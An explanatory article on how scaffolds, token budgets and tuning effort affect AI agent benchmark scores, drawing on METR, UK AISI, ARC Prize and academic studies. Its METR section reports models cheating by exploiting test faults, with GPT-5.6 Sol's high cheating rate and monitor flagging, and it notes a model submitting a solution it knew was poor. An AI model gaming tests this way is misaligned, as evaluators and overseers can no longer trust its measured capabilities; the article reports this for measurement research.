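According to METR, post-training improved GPT-4 by about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. That implies GPT-3.5 Turbo scored roughly 12% in that scaffold, so scaffolding can't have raised its score by more than about 12 points, even from a baseline of zero.

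The researchers put most of their work into the GPT-4 agents and largely reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher in the elaborate scaffolds, so the study probably understates its gain. This would not hold if the basic scaffold also suited GPT-4 better, because the weaker model's baseline would then be too low as well.

METR was concerned that tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo too little would make elicitation gains look smaller, because its researchers compared those gains with the gap between the two models' scores. An 8-point gain is about 0.3 of a 26-point gap. If more tuning had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 6 points, the gap would have been 20 points and the same gain would have been 0.4 of it.

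The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. For some groups of similar tasks, the researchers first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, and kept the group only if the agent sometimes succeeded. GPT-3.5 Turbo would almost certainly have failed the discarded tasks too, so neither it nor GPT-4 would have gained much on them. Leaving them out increases both models' gains in points, and the difference between those gains, without changing which model gained more. If tasks that neither model could do had made up a quarter of the suite, GPT-4's 8-point gain would have been 6 points.

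The researchers also picked tasks they guessed would be suitably difficult for their current agents. If they had mainly GPT-4 in mind, many of the tasks were probably close to the floor for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unequal effort and the choice of tasks both tend to make the stronger model's gain in points look larger by comparison. A larger gain for GPT-4 in this study would be weak evidence that scaffolds help strong models more, especially since GPT-4's 8-point gain could be due to chance.

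### Which failures an evaluator should fix

METR (2024) also published guidelines for elicitation. It asks evaluators to give the model the best available scaffold and tools, then improve the agent on a development set of tasks before running it on a separate test set. After each round, the evaluators read the failed attempts and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What to do if it occurs on the test set |
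|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions, or the model refuses a harmless task | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it as a failure after a reasonable attempt to fix it on the development set |

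A failure is spurious if a small change would fix it on almost any task. The evaluators can stop tuning once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and with either every major type of failure or the five most important causes. Someone outside the team can then read the test transcripts and check that the evaluators followed the procedure.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically. The guidelines suggest checking this by asking another team to try. In a related evaluation protocol, METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the result.

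This standard depends on how much easy improvement remains, so meeting it can take more work for some models than for others. A weak model that often makes formatting mistakes may need weeks of fixes, while a strong one may need a few days.

The guidelines can also change what counts as a scaffold gain. They class simple formatting errors as spurious, so an evaluator should correct them before recording a baseline score. The little-coder scaffold repairs badly formatted tool requests, and its developer's comparison with Aider counts any resulting successes as part of the scaffold's gain. The gain might have been smaller if the developer had first corrected the baseline's formatting errors, as the guidelines advise.

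METR says evaluators should also add a safety margin to the measured result, because a developer or a thief might later improve the model. The size of the margin depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights, for example, has to allow for further training by outsiders. The protocol doesn't set a fixed margin, but it refers evaluators to the 2024 study for rough estimates. A margin based on GPT-4 could be too small for a stronger model if scaffolds help strong models more, or too large if they help weak models more.

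The researchers called the guidelines "reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. METR hoped a small, experienced team could complete the work within a month. But reading and correcting failures takes a lot of labour, and wrongly labelling a failure as spurious or real can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

### Who got the engineer-weeks

For the original time-horizon measurements, Kwa and colleagues did the most elicitation work on o1 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, spending around two to three engineer-weeks of iterative development on each, according to an appendix. They used the same scaffolding for all other models, with at most minor changes. They call their results a "reasonable lower bound" and think some models may be somewhat more capable than measured.

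Most of the models ran in a simple scaffold called Modular, which gave them Python and command-line tools. Kwa and colleagues used different scaffolds for o1 and o1-preview because these models seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback. o1 ran in Triframe, where the model writes a plan, then proposes three actions based on the plan and three not based on it. The model then rates each action twice, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest average rating.

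The extra work went to o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, but also to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a horizon of only 18 minutes, compared with 29 for its successor. Other models may also have benefited from the work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because they shared its scaffold. Part of o1's lead may come from Triframe. To measure how much, researchers would have to run o1 in Modular and the other models in Triframe.

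METR now chooses a scaffold for each model by testing on a small development set. The options include ReAct, Triframe and two commercial coding scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Engineers then adjust the chosen scaffold to fix spurious failures. The main runs use a separate, larger set of tasks, which keeps selection noise from the choice of scaffold out of the final score. But two models on the chart may have run in different scaffolds, so the difference between their time horizons can partly reflect how much each scaffold helped.

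### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into making Claude Code and Codex good at software engineering. Some people therefore suspected that ReAct and Triframe, which METR used for most of its measurements, made models look weaker than they were. In February 2026, METR reported a test of this. A researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared their time horizons with those from earlier runs in ReAct and Triframe, respectively.

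The researcher resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these bootstrap samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in most samples, but not in enough for the difference to be statistically significant. Earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 had also shown no major improvement.

The researcher checked whether the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. The researcher plotted each agent's score at different levels of token use, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so the researcher reran that agent with 32 million tokens, and its horizon barely changed.

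Some transcripts suggested why the scaffolds did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex ended many attempts by offering to do more work, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. People normally use these scaffolds interactively and can correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks give the agent no human help.

The researcher also said that the versions of Claude Code and Codex adapted for the test were "rough around the edges", and that small changes, such as prompting the models not to give up early, might have helped moderately. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might have been much better than GPT-5 at using Codex, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest real difference.

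The test provides little evidence about whether scaffolds help strong models more than weak ones, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were both among the strongest models of 2025. In January 2026, METR published horizons of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The baselines also differed, with ReAct used for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in its own baseline scaffold than in the other's.

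If that pattern is real, switching from ReAct to Triframe helps GPT-5 and hurts Opus 4.5, and no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. But both models are strong and they come from different companies, so the interaction may have more to do with how each company trained its model than with ability.

### What the reports on individual models disclose

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI in November 2025 and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR received an early version of the model on November 4 and the final one on November 7. On November 12, it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

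METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but found only modest gains beyond 5 million. With Codex as the scaffold, the model's time horizon was less than an hour. This is surprising because the model belongs to OpenAI's Codex line, and familiarity with its maker's scaffold should have helped it. METR suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work. The comparison is approximate because METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks as the main scaffold.

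METR's confidence that it had not missed a better approach also depended partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. The report doesn't include the number of staff hours spent on elicitation or configurations tried, so readers can't compare the effort with the two to three engineer-weeks for o1.

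Some of the model's successes came from cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and the researchers confirmed 14 as cheating and marked them as failures. METR (2026) found in June that how it treated cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

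| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 h 42 min | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | not reported | 71 hours |
| Count as success | about 3 h 50 min | over 270 hours |

The 95% interval for Sol runs from 5 to 40 hours if cheating counts as failure. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

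The researchers think that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured gain from a scaffold can also depend on how cheating is scored. Suppose a new prompt stops a model from cheating on ten tasks, and the model then solves four of them honestly. The scaffold gains four successes if cheating counts as failure, but loses six if cheating counts as success. The more often a model cheats, the more its measured gain can depend on this rule.

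OpenAI gave the researchers a guide to setting up Codex and access to Sol's raw reasoning. The report doesn't give a horizon for Sol in Codex or the time spent on elicitation. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve both reports. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

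As of October 6, 2026, the last logged update to METR's time horizons page was from May 8, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR has meanwhile tried another measure, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which spending on an AI agent and spending on human workers achieve the same improvement.

In the first test, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. But the models started from code that volunteers had already improved 78 times, so the test may have been too hard to show small differences between the weaker models.

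METR's report of November 5, 2026 was about the pace of AI development at Anthropic, not elicitation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Even an evaluator with extensive access may therefore be unable to publish what readers need to check its work.

### Are the horizons too low or too high?

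Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee also quotes METR researcher David Rein, who acknowledges the imprecision: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that METR's graph doesn't show what caused the improvements. He thinks much of the recent progress probably came from scaffolds and tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models. Scaffolds can't explain all of the growth, because Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of 6 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 29 minutes for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when both ran in the Modular scaffold with the same Python tool.

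Those models date from 2024, however, and Marcus was writing about later progress. The February 2026 test found no clear benefit from two elaborate scaffolds. But every scaffold it tested gave the model tools, so the results can't show how much of the progress depends on having tools at all.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the opposite complaint, that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI, where the work is messier and the horizons are much shorter. METR largely agrees about the gap, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report treats benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real-world capability. This is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' lower bound because theirs refers to what a model could do on the benchmark's own tasks with better elicitation. A scaffold could therefore raise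 a model's horizon more than its usefulness at work.

Limits on token use may be a more serious problem for comparing scaffold gains. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks. Many earlier models stopped improving after relatively few tokens, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR's check with Claude Code increased the budget only fourfold and most of its tasks are not about cybersecurity. But a limit that is more than enough for a weak model may cut off a strong one while it is still making progress. If a new scaffold uses many more tokens, testing both models under that limit would understate how much the scaffold helps the strong model.

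## How other evaluators and academic groups report elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute imposes a token limit of this kind in some of its tests. To estimate the time horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), its researchers gave every model a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. They kept the limit low and equal so that results would be comparable over time, and they acknowledge that it understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that the researchers can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and it always solved the sixth once they removed it.

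Because recent models benefit more from extra tokens, the cap probably lowers strong models' scores more than weak ones'. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on company networks. It reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate on its cyber tasks. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 100 million takes a little over five doublings, so if a strong model gained 4 points per doubling and a weak one gained 1, the larger budget would widen the gap by about 16 points. The effect depends on the benchmark, though. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

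### The UK institute's checklist and trends report

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's researchers. They should establish a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They should also prevent leaks between development and test tasks, fix egregious failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They should record negative results as well as positive ones.

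An outsider would need a record of failed attempts to judge how much of a best score is luck. The institute keeps these records to help its own teams avoid repeating work, but the checklist doesn't require publishing them. Its post on cyber horizons gives the token budget but not the number of configurations tried or the staff time. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the institute's evaluators point out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much the score would rise with further engineering.

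NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, leaves scaffold design out of its best-practice document and refers readers to other guidance, including METR's protocol.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute's first public overview of its testing, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Each model attempted each task ten times unless otherwise noted in a caption. The charts track the best score so far, and the institute did not intend them for comparing particular models, so readers can't use them to calculate separate scaffold gains for a weak model and a strong one.

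One chart tracks SWE-bench scores over time, comparing the strongest model of each period in a simple ReAct scaffold with the strongest agent that used an outside team's scaffold. The difference peaked in late 2024, when better scaffolding gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". That could mean 40 percentage points or 40% of the baseline. With a baseline of 30%, for example, the new score would be almost 70% on the first reading and almost 42% on the second.

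The gap between the two lines has since narrowed. UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether scores are nearing the benchmark's maximum (a ceiling effect), or whether developers have not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models (unequal tuning). Only the first explanation would mean that stronger models really gain less from scaffolds.

### Low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report "low elicitation" and "high elicitation" scores separately. For the low-elicitation scores, they ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. If the text became too long for the model, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions. For the high-elicitation scores, they took the best results on public leaderboards.

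Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the top scaffolds usually use more computation per task and build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing tests.

They used both kinds of score to forecast results for January 2026. They first fitted a straight line relating models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation.

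The best score in early 2026 was about 81%, about 6 points below the high forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to make their forecasts too low, since their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer. The benchmark probably explains part of the miss. Their curve could rise to 100%, but an agent that failed every task OpenAI later found flawed could score at most 83.6%.

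Checking the low forecast of 54% properly would require running a model from January 2026 in the same simple scaffold. If the forecast was right, the best agents led the simple ones by about 27 points, only slightly less than the 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The convergence that UK AISI observed suggests that the gap had narrowed further, which would make the forecast too low. This evidence is indirect because the institute's simple scaffold differed from the one Pimpale and colleagues used.

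The high scores also depend on which models outside teams chose to tune. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffolds behind these scores almost always differ, and they fitted the high forecast to the leaderboard scores and their own simple runs together. If outside teams mostly tuned the strongest models, the fitted curve would rise too steeply with ability, because some of the gain from tuning would be counted as capability. This could also have contributed to the high forecast's error.

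On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the low- and high-elicitation forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench. The gap between low and high elicitation therefore partly measures how much effort people have put into a benchmark's scaffolds.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A leaderboard can avoid this problem by running every model itself. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe one that covers nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000.

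Kapoor and colleagues found that, before this project, researchers had tested four or more of the listed models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. On the other seven, readers often could not tell whether a difference between two published scores came from the model, the scaffold or both.

The leaderboard names the scaffold behind each result. Most of these scaffolds come from earlier research and suit one benchmark, such as SWE-Agent, which has its own interface for editing code. Kapoor and colleagues also built a generalist scaffold and ran it on three benchmarks. In the published design, only three benchmarks have the two usable scaffolds needed to compare scaffold gains. Gundlach and colleagues later reanalysed the leaderboard's data to study those gains.

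Some models needed separate work even when every model ran in the same scaffold. The software library connecting the scaffolds to the models did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI also removed a setting for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds. If Kapoor and colleagues had ignored these faults, the affected models would have looked worse at using the scaffolds than they were.

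The same instruction can also affect models differently. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are told not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but withheld the answer because it was unsure. A scaffold that overrode this instruction might raise Opus 4.1's score without making it better at research.

Kapoor and colleagues discovered some of these problems by using a language model to examine the logs. They also found in the logs that one customer-service scaffold had leaked benchmark data, so they excluded its results. They share all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which lets others look for further faults. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends sharing transcripts or configuration details for the same reason. It cites SWE-bench, where outsiders could use the public logs to measure the effect of a loophole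 involving the repositories' version history.

### ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

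The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the conditions.

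The 37-point difference between the headline scores doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting called "high". ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
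| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The adapter seems to help most at the settings where Astra did worst in the Standard harness. But every adapter score is close to 100%, so the gain is almost the same as the gap between the baseline and 100%. The scores also depend on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so they aren't success rates, and the usual interpretations of log-odds and the share of failures removed don't apply.

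OpenAI had already objected to the Standard approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

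OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with retained reasoning during training and have it in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards it doesn't represent normal use. The argument is reasonable, although OpenAI benefits from the higher score. If one company's models keep their plans mainly in private reasoning and another's write them into visible notes, discarding the private reasoning will hurt the first company's models more.

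At the same maximum effort, Sol gained 25 points on the public games and the much stronger Astra gained 36 on the semi-private ones. Sol's relative gain was larger, since its score almost tripled while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. The comparison is rough because the games and the software differed.

News coverage often compared scores across the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points rather than 92.

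Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. The 99.95% figure comes from the scaffold's makers and is unverified. Even if it is correct, it can't show that Opus 5 made better use of a scaffold than Astra did. If two models both finish near 100%, the one with the lower baseline gains more points, and the difference in gains is about equal to the gap between the baselines.

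### What readers can learn from each report

The table compares what these evaluators disclose about their scaffolds and tuning.

| | Scaffold | Budget or cost | Tuning | Same scaffold for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, cyber horizons | Described only as simple | 2.5 million tokens per task | Not given | Yes |
| Pimpale and colleagues, low | Tools and prompts published | 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt | Deliberately little | Yes |
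| Pimpale and colleagues, high | Best public entry | Varies | Left to outside teams | No |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Named for each benchmark | Cost of each run logged | Compatibility fixes described | Yes, for each scaffold tested |
| ARC Prize, Standard | Code published | Total cost at each effort setting | No provider-specific features | Yes |
| ARC Prize, Provider Adapter | Code published | Total cost at each effort setting | Maker's own memory features | No |

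METR reports spending two to three engineer-weeks on its most heavily tuned models, and the table contains no comparable figure. Readers can usually find out which scaffold an agent used and what it cost, but not how long people spent improving it.

It is easier to tell whether ARC Prize's results come from tasks that weren't used for development. ARC Prize publishes 25 games that anyone can use for development and takes its headline scores from a semi-private set. OpenAI's results for Sol came from the public games, but OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its products, so it had little opportunity to pick a configuration that scored well by chance.

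### An audit of academic papers

Academic papers usually disclose much less. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. A DeepSeek model screened the titles and abstracts of 112,303 records and selected 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Gringras and Salahshoor then obtained the full text of 4,766 papers to see which settings each one reported. Both independently coded a sample to check the automatic labels.

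They also used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far each paper's strongest model was behind the best publicly available model at the time of testing. They report a median lag of 10.85 points in the abstract and 10.45 in the results section. Both exceed the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The results-section figure covers 12,668 papers, including some without full text.

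The size of the lag depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median lag would be 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that state a date and have a model that could be scored, the median lag is only 3.52 points.

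The assumed 180-day delay may be too short. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it to approximate the time from submission to publication, but researchers run their experiments before they submit. A longer delay would reduce the estimated lag. Papers that state a date may also differ in other ways from those that don't. For instance, medical papers state one far more often than coding papers.

The papers' full texts describe the prompting strategy in 71.9% of cases where it applies. Only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode report whether it was on, and 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18%) disclose every setting that applies. That last share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from early 2026.

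If a paper doesn't report whether the model had tools, readers can't tell what baseline its score represents, so the score is of little use for calculating a scaffold gain. Even full disclosure by the audit's standard wouldn't reveal unequal tuning, because the audit covers settings such as reasoning mode, tools and scaffolding, but not the number of configurations tried or the hours of work. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, but a paper could meet its three core items (the exact model, the kind of capability claimed and the reasoning mode) without naming its scaffold.

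The audit was also limited because it had full text for only about a quarter of the selected papers, with medicine and education overrepresented. A separate check of two broad topics suggested that the search found about 60% of relevant papers. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they measured distance from the best models, not whether any paper's conclusion was wrong. Cost may explain some of the lag, because a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

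To illustrate how the effects of weaker settings could compound, Gringras and Salahshoor take Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and multiply it by a fixed fraction for each of nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. Six fractions are estimates from related experiments, and the other three also involve a change of model. The fraction for scaffolding is 0.53, the same as the ratio between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low and high scores in Pimpale and colleagues' comparison.

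Multiplying by a fixed fraction assumes that a scaffold gives every model the same relative gain. Applying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratio to Opus 4.6 gives a predicted score of about 43% in a simple scaffold. The prediction would be 52% if the two models had equal absolute gains, 56% if they had equal log-odds gains, and 66% if better scaffolding removed the same share of each model's failures.

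## A controlled comparison of five models on GAIA, rescored on four scales

In Starace's GAIA experiment, every model ran in every scaffold on the same questions, so there are no missing scores to guess at. The June 2026 preprint covers three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from weakest to strongest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions three times in each of three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 attempts across the five models.

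The three scaffolds are ReAct, Planner-Actor-Rater, and planner-then-executor. In the last, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a separate role, with no review of the answer.

Starace describes Planner-Actor-Rater as similar to METR's Triframe, but the experiment doesn't test Triframe itself. Starace's rater only judges the finished answer, while Triframe's raters choose among possible actions (METR, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026).

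### The prediction and the interaction test

Starace tested the registered prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models by fitting two logistic regressions that controlled for each question's difficulty. The first gave each scaffold the same log-odds effect on all five models, and the second let the effect vary by model. The second fitted significantly better (χ² = 82.95 with 8 degrees of freedom, using all runs).

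That figure probably overstates the evidence. If one model always fails a question that the others can solve, its three failures are little more evidence than one would be, but the regression treats them as almost independent. Dividing the statistic by three as a rough correction gives 27.7, which is still significant at the 0.001 level.

The test shows only that at least one scaffold affected some models differently from others. With all runs included, the evidence for that difference comes from the planner-then-executor scaffold. When the scaffold changed from ReAct to Planner-Actor-Rater, no model's log-odds gain differed significantly from Opus's, and Haiku's gain was almost identical to Opus's.

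Starace concluded that the prediction had failed, mainly because Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds on Level 2 once runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded. That conclusion depends on treating Opus as the most capable model, but with ReAct, Opus scored 55.8% on Level 2, below Gemini (69.4%) and GPT-5.5 (76.4%). Gemini and GPT-5.5 both gained less than Opus from Planner-Actor-Rater and from planner-then-executor. If capability is measured by ReAct score, their smaller gains fit the prediction.

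The prediction also held among the Anthropic models on Level 1. Without the faulty runs, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the questions are hard. Or Opus may have had little room to improve on Level 1, where it already scored 83% with ReAct, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

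### Four scales, with and without the faulty runs

The next two tables, calculated from Starace's published counts for Level 2, show how results changed when Planner-Actor-Rater replaced ReAct. The first table leaves out the runs affected by the fault.

| Fault-free runs | Success rate | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Failures removed | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 31.4% → 50.7% | 19.3 points | 1.61 | 28.1% | 0.81 |
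| Sonnet | 52.3% → 74.4% | 22.1 points | 1.42 | 46.3% | 0.97 |
| Opus | 55.8% → 83.7% | 27.9 points | 1.50 | 63.2% | 1.40 |
| Gemini | 69.4% → 75.2% | 5.8 points | 1.08 | 19.0% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% → 77.9% | 1.6 points | 1.02 | 6.6% | 0.09 |

Opus has the largest gain on three scales, and Haiku has the largest relative gain. The fault affected only the Anthropic models, so the second table leaves out Gemini and GPT-5.5, whose results don't change.

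| All runs | Success rate | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Failures removed | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 31.4% → 42.6% | 11.2 points | 1.36 | 16.4% | 0.48 |
| Sonnet | 52.3% → 62.0% | 9.7 points | 1.19 | 20.3% | 0.40 |
| Opus | 55.8% → 69.8% | 14.0 points | 1.25 | 31.6% | 0.60 |

The same models lead on the same scales, but the absolute and log-odds gains no longer rise steadily from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. Sonnet now gains less than Haiku on both.

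It is also uncertain whether Opus gained more than Haiku. Without the faulty runs, Opus's gain is 8.6 points larger, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the gains are independent, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 20 points. Starace's regression, which pools both levels, puts Haiku's gain 0.53 below Opus's on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 1.06 below to nearly zero.

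The comparison with the other companies' models is much clearer. Opus gained 26 points more than GPT-5.5 and 22 more than Gemini, and both differences exceed four standard errors. In the fault-free runs, Opus started below both models and finished above them, so its gain was larger on every order-preserving scale. With all runs included, Opus finished below both, and its gain in points was no longer significantly larger than Gemini's.

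On Level 1, Sonnet, the middle Anthropic model, gained the most. With the faulty runs excluded, it scored 12.9 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater than with ReAct, while Haiku gained 2.4 points and Opus lost 2.4. Only Sonnet's change was statistically significant.

A buyer might instead compare cost per correct answer. Across all Level 2 runs, switching to Planner-Actor-Rater cut this cost from $0.83 to $0.65 for Haiku but raised it from $0.57 to $0.86 for Opus. Starace estimated these costs from token counts, and the intervals are wide. Gemini with planner-then-executor cost $0.23 per correct answer and had the highest Level 2 score in the study, 86.0%.

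### When a scaffold helps one model and hurts another

Planner-then-executor produced a difference that rescaling can't remove. The table shows the change in Level 2 score, in percentage points, when planner-then-executor replaced each of the other scaffolds. It excludes the faulty runs and gives Starace's 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Replacing ReAct | Replacing Planner-Actor-Rater |
|---|---|---|
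| Haiku | −6.9 (−16.1 to +2.6) | −26.2 (−35.8 to −16.8) |
| Sonnet | +18.6 (+9.3 to +28.4) | −3.5 (−11.6 to +4.3) |
| Opus | +26.6 (+18.8 to +34.8) | −1.3 (−6.6 to +3.5) |
| Gemini | +16.7 (+9.3 to +24.0) | +10.9 (+3.5 to +18.6) |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.8 (−1.6 to +13.2) | +4.3 (−0.8 to +8.9) |

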